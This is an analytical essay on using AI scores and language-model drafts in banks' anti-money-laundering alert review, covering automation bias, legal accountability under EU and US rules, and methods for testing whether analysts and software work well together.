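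The developers then divided the work among several agents, including one that checks the finished draft against the underlying data. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the results. The paper reports that drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time, but neither figure was measured. The developers got 61% by taking the investigators' efficiency rating, 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, and dividing it by 5. With this method, even the lowest rating would count as a 20% saving. The rating is close to the middle of the scale, so it is better evidence that experienced investigators found the drafts moderately useful.

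Bagashvili did measure time, which fell by about half when staff at the Georgian bank used a language model. The number of corrections they needed fell from 1.23 to 0.71 per task. Their satisfaction rose by one point on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only slightly. As with the fraud analysts, people's feelings about the help improved more clearly than their results. No task required staff to decide whether an alert deserved an STR, so the thesis supports using language models to gather and translate material but provides little evidence about using them to judge it.

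The Omaha bank FNBO claims a similar time saving from its AI agents. Verafin, which supplies the agents, says only that they halved the time spent on sanctions alerts and on enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on higher-risk customers. Verafin has an interest in the result, and both tasks differ from reviewing ordinary transaction alerts.

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* gives a much lower figure for AI that supports investigators, a 15 to 20% rise in productivity. McKinsey is arguing for agents that work more independently, so it has a reason to stress the limits of AI that only supports investigators. The two figures may also be compatible. If research takes a third of review time, halving the research shortens the review by a sixth, and analysts can complete 20% more reviews.

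The financial services company OnePay designed its own agent to collect data from many systems at once, search the web and write a structured report, leaving the judgement to people. This division of labour is sensible if the analyst can still see how the agent chose its material.

### Checking the text instead of the payments

An analyst working from raw records has to decide which payments matter and what they might indicate. A fluent machine-written draft gives her a selection of payments and an interpretation of them before she starts. She can still check that the dates, names and amounts are right, but she may never ask whether a different set of payments would support a different interpretation.

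Suppose an assistant drafts a report on the café owner that correctly describes her six deposits and the transfers that followed. The analyst checks every sentence against the records and finds no errors. But the draft leaves out that the café took in the same amount of cash each summer for five years, and that the importer refunded two of the transfers. The analyst would have found both facts if she had read the account history from the beginning. A reassuring summary can also leave out the one payment that should have worried her.

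*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* proposes that every recommendation should cite the records behind it and state how uncertain it is. This should make invented details much easier to catch, because the analyst can check each citation. It will help less with omissions, because a record left out of the draft has no citation to check. To find omissions, somebody has to look at the account independently, as the crime-linkage analysts did when they went back to their own tables.

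Omissions in machine-written summaries could easily cancel the savings from cheaper reviews. Suppose an assistant halves the cost of a review at the invented bank to €10, which saves €100,000 a month. Its summaries leave out the decisive record in 10% of the 500 reportable alerts, and analysts who rely on them close all 50 of these. The analysts still catch 80% of the other 450, so they find 360 reportable alerts instead of 400. The 40 extra misses cost €200,000, twice what the bank saves. The bank would break even if the summaries left out the decisive record in 5% of reportable alerts.

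The assistant could also make analysts better at the remaining cases. If clearer files raised their catch rate on the other 450 from 80% to 90%, they would find 405, and the assistant would be worth having despite its omissions. These rates are invented, and a bank would need to know the real ones. It can't get them by asking analysts to rate the drafts, because analysts who see only the draft can't mark it down for omitting a payment they don't know about.

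Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. This is hard for a new graduate working as a first-level analyst, who may have learned the job by reading summaries and never built a case from the payments. Banks could have analysts work through some cases without the assistant, partly so that they stay able to notice what a summary has left out.

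The wording of a draft can also affect people outside the bank. Nahimana and Gaba designed the explanations from their Rwandan mobile-money model to go directly into the narrative section of the STR. This saves typing, but an analyst at the national FIU may then mistake the model's reasons for the findings of someone who examined the account. And if a bank's assistant always describes a pattern in the same words, a national FIU that filters reports by keyword might miss every report of that pattern, whereas human writers would have varied the wording.

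## Who is answerable for the decision, and what does the law ask of the analyst?

The legal duty to report normally stays with the bank, even when an analyst closes an alert because its score was low or submits a report that a language model drafted. American banks must report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect money laundering. If a bank's records gave it reason for suspicion, it could therefore break the law by not reporting, even if its software closed the alert and no employee saw it.

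Individuals can be answerable too. In Britain, a bank employee can commit a crime by failing to report a suspicion to the bank's reporting officer. In the United States, Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, agreed in 2017 to pay $250,000 and stay out of compliance work at such companies for three years. The failings he accepted responsibility for included a system in which the analysts who filed STRs generally did not get the fraud department's information about suspect outlets.

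A bank that stops closing alerts automatically and labels them for analysts instead, as one European bank did, moves responsibility for a missed launderer from the managers who chose the threshold to the analyst who closed the alert. Whether that is fair depends on whether the analyst can see the evidence, understand the score, change the outcome and give reasons for it. A bank could easily allow one of these without the others, for instance by letting analysts overrule a score they cannot check.

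### The AI Act names automation bias

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the software's limits, notice faults and keep in mind that people may follow its output automatically or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the software must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

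These articles deal with understanding the score and changing the outcome, but they do not require an overseer to look for evidence beyond the software's output. An analyst who understands automation bias can still miss a launderer if she never opens the account history.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act places too much of the burden on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can display a warning about over-reliance, but the bank decides how much time an analyst has for each alert. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A court could check that the warning was displayed but would struggle to establish whether an analyst was "aware" of her own bias at the time.

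Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, probably does not apply to most of these analysts. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. It includes credit scoring but makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud. Under recital 59, software that national financial intelligence units use for administrative analysis of information under anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law enforcement software.

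A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create binding rules. This recital also fits some national FIUs better than others. Italy's FIU is part of the central bank, so its analysis looks administrative. The Dutch unit matches reports against current police investigations, which is closer to police work. Germany's 2023 law sets its own limits on what the German unit's software may do.

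The oversight rules do not apply yet, even to systems that are clearly high-risk. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them for many such systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date is 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

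### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits software from making decisions alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a customer. Having an employee click "approve" does not avoid the prohibition. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

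The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When OQ asked for information about the score, SCHUFA told her what it was and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

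The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise OQ would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender that made the decision could not explain it and the agency, which could, had supposedly made no decision.

A company that sells banks money-laundering scores on their customers could be in much the same position as SCHUFA if banks relied on those scores to close accounts. The ruling should matter less when a bank calculates its own scores, because the customer can then take both her complaint and her questions to the bank.

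It is unclear how strongly a bank can draw on a score before the score becomes the decision. According to the German court that referred OQ's case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. But frequent agreement does not always mean that staff relied on the score. The invented bank's analysts agreed with 99.2% of the low labels without seeing them, because nearly all of those customers were innocent. It would be more informative to ask what staff looked at before they decided, and whether they had time to look at anything except the score.

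### Which decisions need a person?

The GDPR allows exceptions to its restrictions on automated decisions where EU law authorises such decisions and includes safeguards. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, seems to provide such an exception in *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). Banks may use automated processes or AI to make decisions, but some of those decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report (STR).

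For the café owner, the rules would work out roughly like this:

| What the bank does | Must a person intervene? | Can she get an explanation and object? |
|---|---|---|
| Closes her alert | Not on the list | In principle |
| Files an STR about her | Not on the list | No |
| Starts checking her more closely | Yes | Yes |
| Ends her account | Yes | Yes |

The list mostly protects customers from wrongful treatment by the bank. It does little to prevent missed laundering, because it does not include closing an alert. A lawyer might argue that automatically closing alerts reduces the monitoring of a customer, and that reducing due diligence requires a person. The argument is plausible because ongoing monitoring is a due diligence measure, but the article does not settle it.

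The exception for STRs can also weaken the right to an explanation. If the bank closes the café owner's account because it has reported her twice, it cannot tell her why, because the law forbids telling customers about reports. She might get a vague reference to the bank's risk policy, which would be hard to challenge. Whoever reviews that decision inside the bank may be the only person able to question the reports behind it.

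Article 76 also limits such systems to data the bank obtained through customer due diligence. This could exclude some of the most useful data. Bank X's largest improvement, for example, came from its marketing department's data on neighbourhoods. On a strict reading, a bank might also have to leave out whether a customer's contacts had been the subject of STRs, since STRs fall under a different chapter of the regulation. OCBC's money-mule model uses this information as an input. An analyst who could see the excluded information herself would then have a good reason to look beyond the score.

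### Italy asks for a reason

Italy's FIU, the UIF, has issued more specific instructions on what counts as a suspicion. The instructions replaced rules from 2011 and took effect on 1 July 2026. According to *Anti-money laundering* (Cimmarusti, 2026), firms may use AI to detect anomalies if it complies with other applicable rules and uses "objective and verifiable data", and if people assess the results.

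The instructions also list six things that do not justify an STR on their own:

- a discrepancy that came up during customer checks
- a high risk rating for the customer
- negative information about the customer
- information from another firm
- a request for information from the authorities
- precautionary measures against the customer in criminal proceedings

An Italian analyst therefore cannot report the café owner just because software rates the owner high-risk. The analyst has to explain what is suspicious about the owner's behaviour, and should be careful about combining items on the list. If a hostile newspaper article raised the owner's rating, treating the article and the high rating as separate grounds for suspicion largely counts the same evidence twice.

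Somebody at the bank may also have to defend the report later. If the UIF asks for a correction or more detail and gets no answer within 30 days, it passes the report to investigators with a note that the firm did not cooperate. An analyst who wrote the report from her own reading of the account should find such a request easier to answer than one who approved a machine-written draft a month earlier. The report must not identify its author, even by job title, so the analyst can be answerable to her bank without the customer learning who she is.

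These rules seem well designed to reduce defensive reporting. At least every six months, the UIF will send each firm a list of its reports that lacked sufficient risk factors and a list of those the UIF considers low-risk. If the invented bank filed 400 sound reports and 400 out of caution, many of the cautious ones should appear on these lists. But the lists would omit the 100 reportable alerts that the bank's analysts had closed, because the UIF never received them.

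Cimmarusti does not describe a matching rule that a low rating is insufficient grounds for closing an alert. If a bank requires a careful argument for each report but only a click for each closure, analysts will have one more reason to accept low scores. In its report on 2025, the UIF (2026) credits software with finding patterns that traditional methods miss, but cautions against using automated models uncritically. That caution should apply equally to low and high scores.

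### The American proposal looks at the whole programme

American regulators are putting less emphasis on individual decisions. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists four core parts, none of which requires a person to read every alert: internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and staff training.

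FinCEN's full proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), would give banks some reason to use AI without requiring them to. It states that responsible experiments with new technology would not by themselves increase a bank's risk of enforcement. FinCEN's director would also consider whether a bank had used AI effectively when deciding whether to act against it.

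Under the proposal, a bank with a properly designed programme would face serious action only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. One analyst closing an alert by mistake would hardly qualify. But FinCEN's examples of failure include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, and a bank repeatedly ignoring warnings because it has too few resources. A badly chosen threshold that closed thousands of alerts could plausibly be such a failure.

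Analysts can warn a bank that its system is failing. FinCEN expects banks to learn of problems from backlogs and from the staff who run the programme, among other sources. Suppose an analyst tells her manager that three launderers in a month had low scores and that all three paid the same importer. If the bank does nothing, her message could later be evidence that the bank knew of the problem. To give such warnings, analysts must be able to see some low-scoring cases and have somewhere to report what they notice.

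The proposal would also discourage auditors and examiners from replacing a bank's judgement with their own. This would spare banks from arguing over every closed alert, but it could make a poor threshold harder to challenge unless the auditor had figures on what the software was missing.

The consultation closed on 9 June. In July the Federal Reserve announced plans to amend its own programme requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Joins Banking Regulators to Overhaul Financial Crime-Fighting Rules* (2026). In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) still described FinCEN's rule as a proposal.

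Three bank regulators have already replaced their guidance on statistical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), ten days after FinCEN issued its proposal. The new guidance covers the testing, monitoring and governance of models, but it is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the earlier guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

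The guidance excludes simple rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these systems are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a random forest that scores the café owner's alert, but not a language model that summarises her account. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

### Does compulsory review help anyone?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials can depart from its advice, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Its author, Ben Green, argues that such rules often make matters worse because people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, if review does not work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and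 lets the agency and its supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

A bank analyst may have four minutes for each alert, see only a score and a summary, and have to enter her name when she closes the case. She is then what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

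Compulsory review can also take time from more useful work. Suppose a law required the invented bank to have analysts read the 2,000 alerts in its lowest score band. At €20 each, this would cost €40,000 a month. Five of those alerts would be reportable, and analysts who catch 80% of reportable alerts would find four. For the same money, colleagues could reread 2,000 of the high-scoring alerts that analysts had closed. About 48 of those would be reportable, so second readers who caught only half would find about 24.

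The evidence on overrides partly supports Green. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions by overriding software, although they had full authority to disagree. But the Allegheny County hotline staff, who had information of their own, caught many scores that were too low. This suggests that Green's first objection overgeneralizes about people and is more convincing as a claim about the conditions in which many of them work.

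Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers catch what the data leave out, such as the building work at the café. This is a good reason to let analysts telephone a branch or search a company register, but it doesn't support a review in which they see only the model's inputs.

Their other main reply is that a human decision can be contested. Somebody who has lost her bank account should be able to reach a person who can listen to her explanation and reverse the decision, which would be valuable even if reviewers were no more accurate than the software. The argument is strong for account closures but does not apply to STRs, because the customer is not allowed to know about one. If the software wrongly closes an alert about a launderer, the launderer will not complain, and the victims of the original crime will never hear of it.

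Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. Banks already face a similar requirement for other models. Dutch supervisors told Kuiper and colleagues that a bank had to run a new credit risk model alongside its existing methods for at least three years before they could approve it. Three years would be too long for models that detect money laundering, because criminals change their methods faster than that. A shorter trial would still require the bank that chose the system to prove that it works before asking an analyst to answer for the results.

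## How can an organisation test whether analysts and software work well together?

Before a bank holds analysts responsible for the results, it needs to prove that its system works by comparing three arrangements on the same cases: analysts without the software's scores, the software alone, and analysts with the scores. It needs the first to measure what the software adds and the second to measure what the analysts add.

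Each arrangement should also pass on the same number of customers, because one that passes on more will usually find more launderers. Suppose the invented bank sends 800 of its 10,000 monthly alerts to second-level analysts. Reading all 10,000 before choosing them costs €200,000. Of the 10,000 alerts, 500 are reportable, and each one the bank misses costs it €5,000.

| Who chooses the 800 | Reportable alerts found | Cost of first reviews | Cost of misses | Total |
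|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without scores | 400 | €200,000 | €500,000 | €700,000 |
| Software alone | 390 | €0 | €550,000 | €550,000 |
| Analysts with scores | 426 | €200,000 | €370,000 | €570,000 |

Analysts who see scores find the most launderers, but software alone is slightly cheaper because the first reviews cost more than the 36 additional finds are worth. If each missed launderer cost €10,000, analysts who see scores would be cheapest.

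The bank can test the software alone without letting it decide anything. The bank lists the 800 alerts that the software scored highest and has second-level analysts investigate any that their first-level colleagues closed. The second-level analysts should not know which list an alert came from.

### Do people and AI usually do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27)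 in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as analysts do with alerts.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a bank should expect AI scores to help its third-level analysts more than its new graduates.

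According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the review found no clear overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same team found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse a larger body of work on generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that included a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

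Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support for having software gather records and an analyst judge them. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it applies more to machine-written summaries than to alert scores. The agents may have misread some experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

One reason for the losses may be that participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people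 got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it rested on 24 results and the true effect could easily be zero. No experiment had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, anti-money-laundering analysts often get explanations and seldom learn whether they were right, which was the least promising arrangement in this analysis.

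Results varied so much between experiments that these averages can't predict what will happen at a particular bank. They are a good reason for a bank to run its own test.

### How many closed alerts should a bank reread?

Some Dutch banks review random samples of auto-closed alerts to get around the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for the alerts that people check. Germany's governing parties asked for similar checks on the reports that the national FIU's filter rejects. Even if a sample contains no reportable alerts, there may be some among the alerts that weren't sampled.

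Suppose the invented bank auto-closes its 2,000 lowest-scoring alerts, and analysts reread 300 of them and find nothing reportable. If 1% of the closed alerts were reportable, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the share is no higher than about 1%, or 20 alerts. (Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives roughly the same limit.) But 20 misses would cost €100,000, and closing the alerts saved only €40,000 in reviews.

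Analysts would have to reread a random sample of about 900 different alerts, and find none reportable, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than five reportable alerts remain. If there were five, each would have a 55% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance of missing all five would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Rereading 900 alerts would cost €18,000, more than the €15,000 net gain from closing the alerts.

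These figures hold only if the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of reportable alerts, the bank learns as much from 300 reviews as it would from 240 perfect ones.

| Share of reportable alerts reviewers catch | Upper limit if 300 reviews find nothing | Reviews needed to show fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 900 |
| 80% | 25 | 1,130 |
| 50% | 40 | 1,800 |

The lower rows may be more realistic. The Dutch Banking Association warns that samples tend to be small and that analysts often review them in a simplified way, for example without contacting the customer. A larger sample also won't help reviewers find a kind of laundering they can't recognise.

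The invented bank actually has five reportable alerts among the 2,000, and reviewers who read 300 would miss all five in about 44% of months. Pooling the monthly results helps, but slowly. Over a year, perfect reviewers reading 300 alerts a month would find about nine reportable ones, and the upper limit would be about 0.42%, still just above the 0.4% at which closing alerts stops being worthwhile.

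Random samples are much better at detecting a serious failure. If a fault in the model left 40 reportable alerts among the 2,000, reviewers who made no mistakes would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300. A bank can also check what its monitoring missed by looking at suspicious transaction reports (STRs) that began with referrals from front-line staff, as the Wolfsberg Group suggests. This costs little, but it finds only the kinds of case that staff notice.

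### Planting known cases in the queue

A bank can also test analysts on cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and recording how many each screener finds. A bank could disguise old laundering cases with new names and dates, mix them into the queue, and remove them before anyone files an STR.

The bank could test directly for over-reliance by showing the same planted case with a low label to some analysts and with no label to others. If the label cut the analysts' catch rate from 80% to 50%, about 100 planted cases in each group would be enough to show the difference clearly.

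The planted cases have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport screeners rate 600 X-ray images containing planted threats. The screeners judged that about a third had visible faults or showed implausible scenes. Screeners at that airport found 88% of planted threats, but they may find fewer real ones if fakes are easier to spot. An invented café owner would need several years of believable payments and an entry in the company register, or a careful analyst would notice that she did not exist.

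Planting cases can also change the behaviour that the bank wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known T to 250 ordinary ones, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each letter. If this carries over to alerts, planting cases would make analysts better at finding similar ones, which is useful but would make the test results too favourable.

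The bank can limit this effect by planting cases slowly. Its 6,000 low-labelled alerts include 60 reportable ones, so planting 200 cases in one month would more than quadruple the share worth reporting. Planting 20 a month for ten months would raise that share by only about a third.

Old cases also include only schemes that somebody caught, so they can't show whether analysts would recognise a type of scheme that nobody at the bank has ever spotted.

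### Giving two analysts the same alert

In blind double review, two analysts read the same alerts without seeing each other's decisions. The organisation can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many cases both missed.

Suppose two analysts each find 400 reportable alerts, and 320 of these are the same. The second analyst has then found 80% of the alerts the first one found. If she is equally good at finding the alerts the first one missed, her 400 must be 80% of the total, which is therefore 500. Together the analysts found 480, so they missed about 20.

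But analysts often find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones. If 360 of the cases they found were the same, the calculation would give a total of 444 instead of the true 500. The bank would then think that neither analyst had found four of the cases, when the real number was 60.

Two analysts who both see a misleading score are more likely to make the same mistake, so at least one of them should work without it. A third analyst can then settle their disagreements without knowing who had the score. Having two analysts review every alert would double the cost of first reviews, so most banks could afford it only for a sample. Becker and colleagues describe mixed results from laboratory studies on whether a second reader reduces the tendency to miss rare targets.

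### Hiding the score at random

The best way to measure a score's effect on analysts is to show it for a random half of the customers and hide it for the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that an organisation can compare the two groups even when nobody knows the right answer to every case.

Suppose the invented bank puts 5,000 alerts in each group, and second-level analysts confirm 213 reportable alerts where the score was visible and 200 where it was hidden. Because the alerts were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of reportable ones. If that number is 250, analysts missed 37 with the score and 50 without it. If it is 300, they missed 87 and 100. The difference is 13 in both cases, so the bank can estimate the improvement without knowing the total number of reportable alerts, though it would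 need that total to calculate the analysts' catch rate.

A difference of 13 in one month could easily be due to chance, and the bank would need about a year of similar results to distinguish it from chance. The bank should also compare results for low-scoring and high-scoring alerts separately. In the earlier example, showing the labels helped overall but cut the number of low-scoring cases that analysts found from 48 to 30. With half the alerts in each group, that harm would probably become clear within about four months, well before the overall benefit did.

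Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a recommendation about bail in a random selection of cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not reduce the judge's rate of wrong decisions, and following it every time would have done worse.

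A bank should assign each customer, rather than each alert, to one of the two groups. If the café owner's first alert came with a score and her second without one, the analyst reviewing the second could read about the score in the notes on the first. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in their child-protection trial by keeping each family in the same group when somebody reported it again. A similar trial elsewhere randomised by team and day, so families who were reported again were increasingly likely to have already been exposed to the score. A bank should also keep linked customers, such as the café owner and her other companies, in the same group.

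Even then, the same analysts would work with both groups of alerts, so what they learned from visible scores could affect how they judged alerts without them. That would make the score's effect look smaller. The bank would also need to hide the score from second-level analysts when they decide which alerts are reportable, or it would be partly measuring the score's influence on their decisions.

If the bank's systems can't hide scores from individual analysts, the bank can introduce the scores team by team. With six teams, one team chosen at random could start each month. The bank would compare teams that had the scores with teams still waiting for them, so a seasonal rise in laundering would affect both groups. The order has to be random because managers might otherwise start with the most enthusiastic team. With so few teams, though, one unusually good team could distort the result, and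 the bank has no comparison group once every team has the scores.

### Warning signs in routine data

Case systems already record decisions, review times and comments. A bank can use these records to decide where to look for problems, but each warning sign could also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree with nearly every low label | They follow the label without checking | Nearly all these customers are innocent | Hide the label on some alerts |
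| Reviews of low-scoring alerts get shorter | Analysts have stopped looking | The cases are simple, or analysts have become faster | Plant known cases |
| Many closures give the same reason in the same words | Analysts copy comments without reading the file | One rule keeps flagging the same harmless activity | Compare some comments with the payments |

Review times are particularly hard to interpret, because an analyst who spends longer on a file may not be reading more of it. In the letter-search experiment, students took about 3.0 seconds to decide that there was no target when the researchers had added known targets elsewhere in the task, and 2.8 seconds otherwise. However, eye tracking in a later experiment showed that planted targets did not make people inspect more items. They seem to have got better at knowing where to look.

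A Hong Kong supervisory review found that some banks had closed alerts without sufficient justification, according to Timothy Loh's *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering*. But a well-written reason for closing an alert is only weak evidence that the analyst reviewed it carefully, especially if a language model wrote the reason.

### What should count as success?

STRs are the easiest outcome to count, and they are plentiful enough for a trial. But a score that makes analysts more defensive will also increase the number of STRs. The Wolfsberg Group criticises the ratio of alerts to STRs because it measures quantity rather than usefulness. The group considers direct feedback from the authorities the best indicator of quality. Without it, the group suggests checking whether a report came from a complex investigation, identified a network or concerned an official priority. These are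 reasonable substitutes, but they could undervalue a short report that gives the police the one account number they need.

Police use of the reports is closer to what matters, though it also depends on how busy the police are. This is less of a problem in a randomised trial, because a shortage of detectives should affect both groups equally. If the invented bank filed about 400 STRs a month and police followed up 4% of them, each group would have only about eight follow-ups a month, so it would take a long time to detect even a fairly large difference.

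The child-protection trials came closer to measuring whether harm was prevented, which is the real aim. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which included children who had moved to another county. Baron and colleagues counted later reports of maltreatment, a less direct measure because some harm goes unreported.

A bank could try something similar with money mules by comparing how much stolen money passed through customers' accounts in each group. Fraud victims often complain, so this figure would depend less on the analysts' opinions. But it would miss criminals who moved to another bank, so a fall at one bank would not prove that fraud had fallen overall. Many other kinds of laundering have no comparable measure. For those, the most practical outcome is probably the number of reportable cases confirmed by experienced analysts who have not seen the score.

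### What banks and supervisors propose

AMLA (2026), the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, consulted from 3 June to 3 September on draft guidelines for monitoring customers, and the results are still to come. The draft covers how firms should design monitoring with manual or automated controls, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026).

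Banks want more freedom to replace old systems without a long trial. The Dutch Banking Association says that running the old and new systems in parallel should not be a default requirement, and the Wolfsberg Group wants regulators to reject the idea. Parallel running is expensive and can lead to a demand that the new system find every case the old one did. But it lets a bank compare both systems on the same customers, so a short parallel run seems worth the cost when the bank has no better way to compare them.

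To find missed cases, the Wolfsberg Group prefers testing entirely new models on customers who triggered no alert. Banks often lower an existing threshold slightly, for example by 10%, and examine the additional alerts, but the group expects this to reveal little. At the invented bank, testing a new model might find some of the 125 reportable customers whom the rules missed. Rereading closed alerts could not find them because they never triggered an alert.

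The Dutch association recommends checking a new model's performance on each type of laundering, because good overall results can hide a serious weakness in detecting one type. It also suggests that a bank could show improvement by finding more STRs or producing fewer false alarms. These tests measure the software against analysts' decisions, so they can't show whether the software has made those decisions worse.

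A trial with hidden scores would fill this gap. It would also fit the association's proposal that everyone involved agree on the evidence and criteria before a new system goes live. Early agreement matters because a bank that chose its measure of success afterwards could probably find one that had improved.
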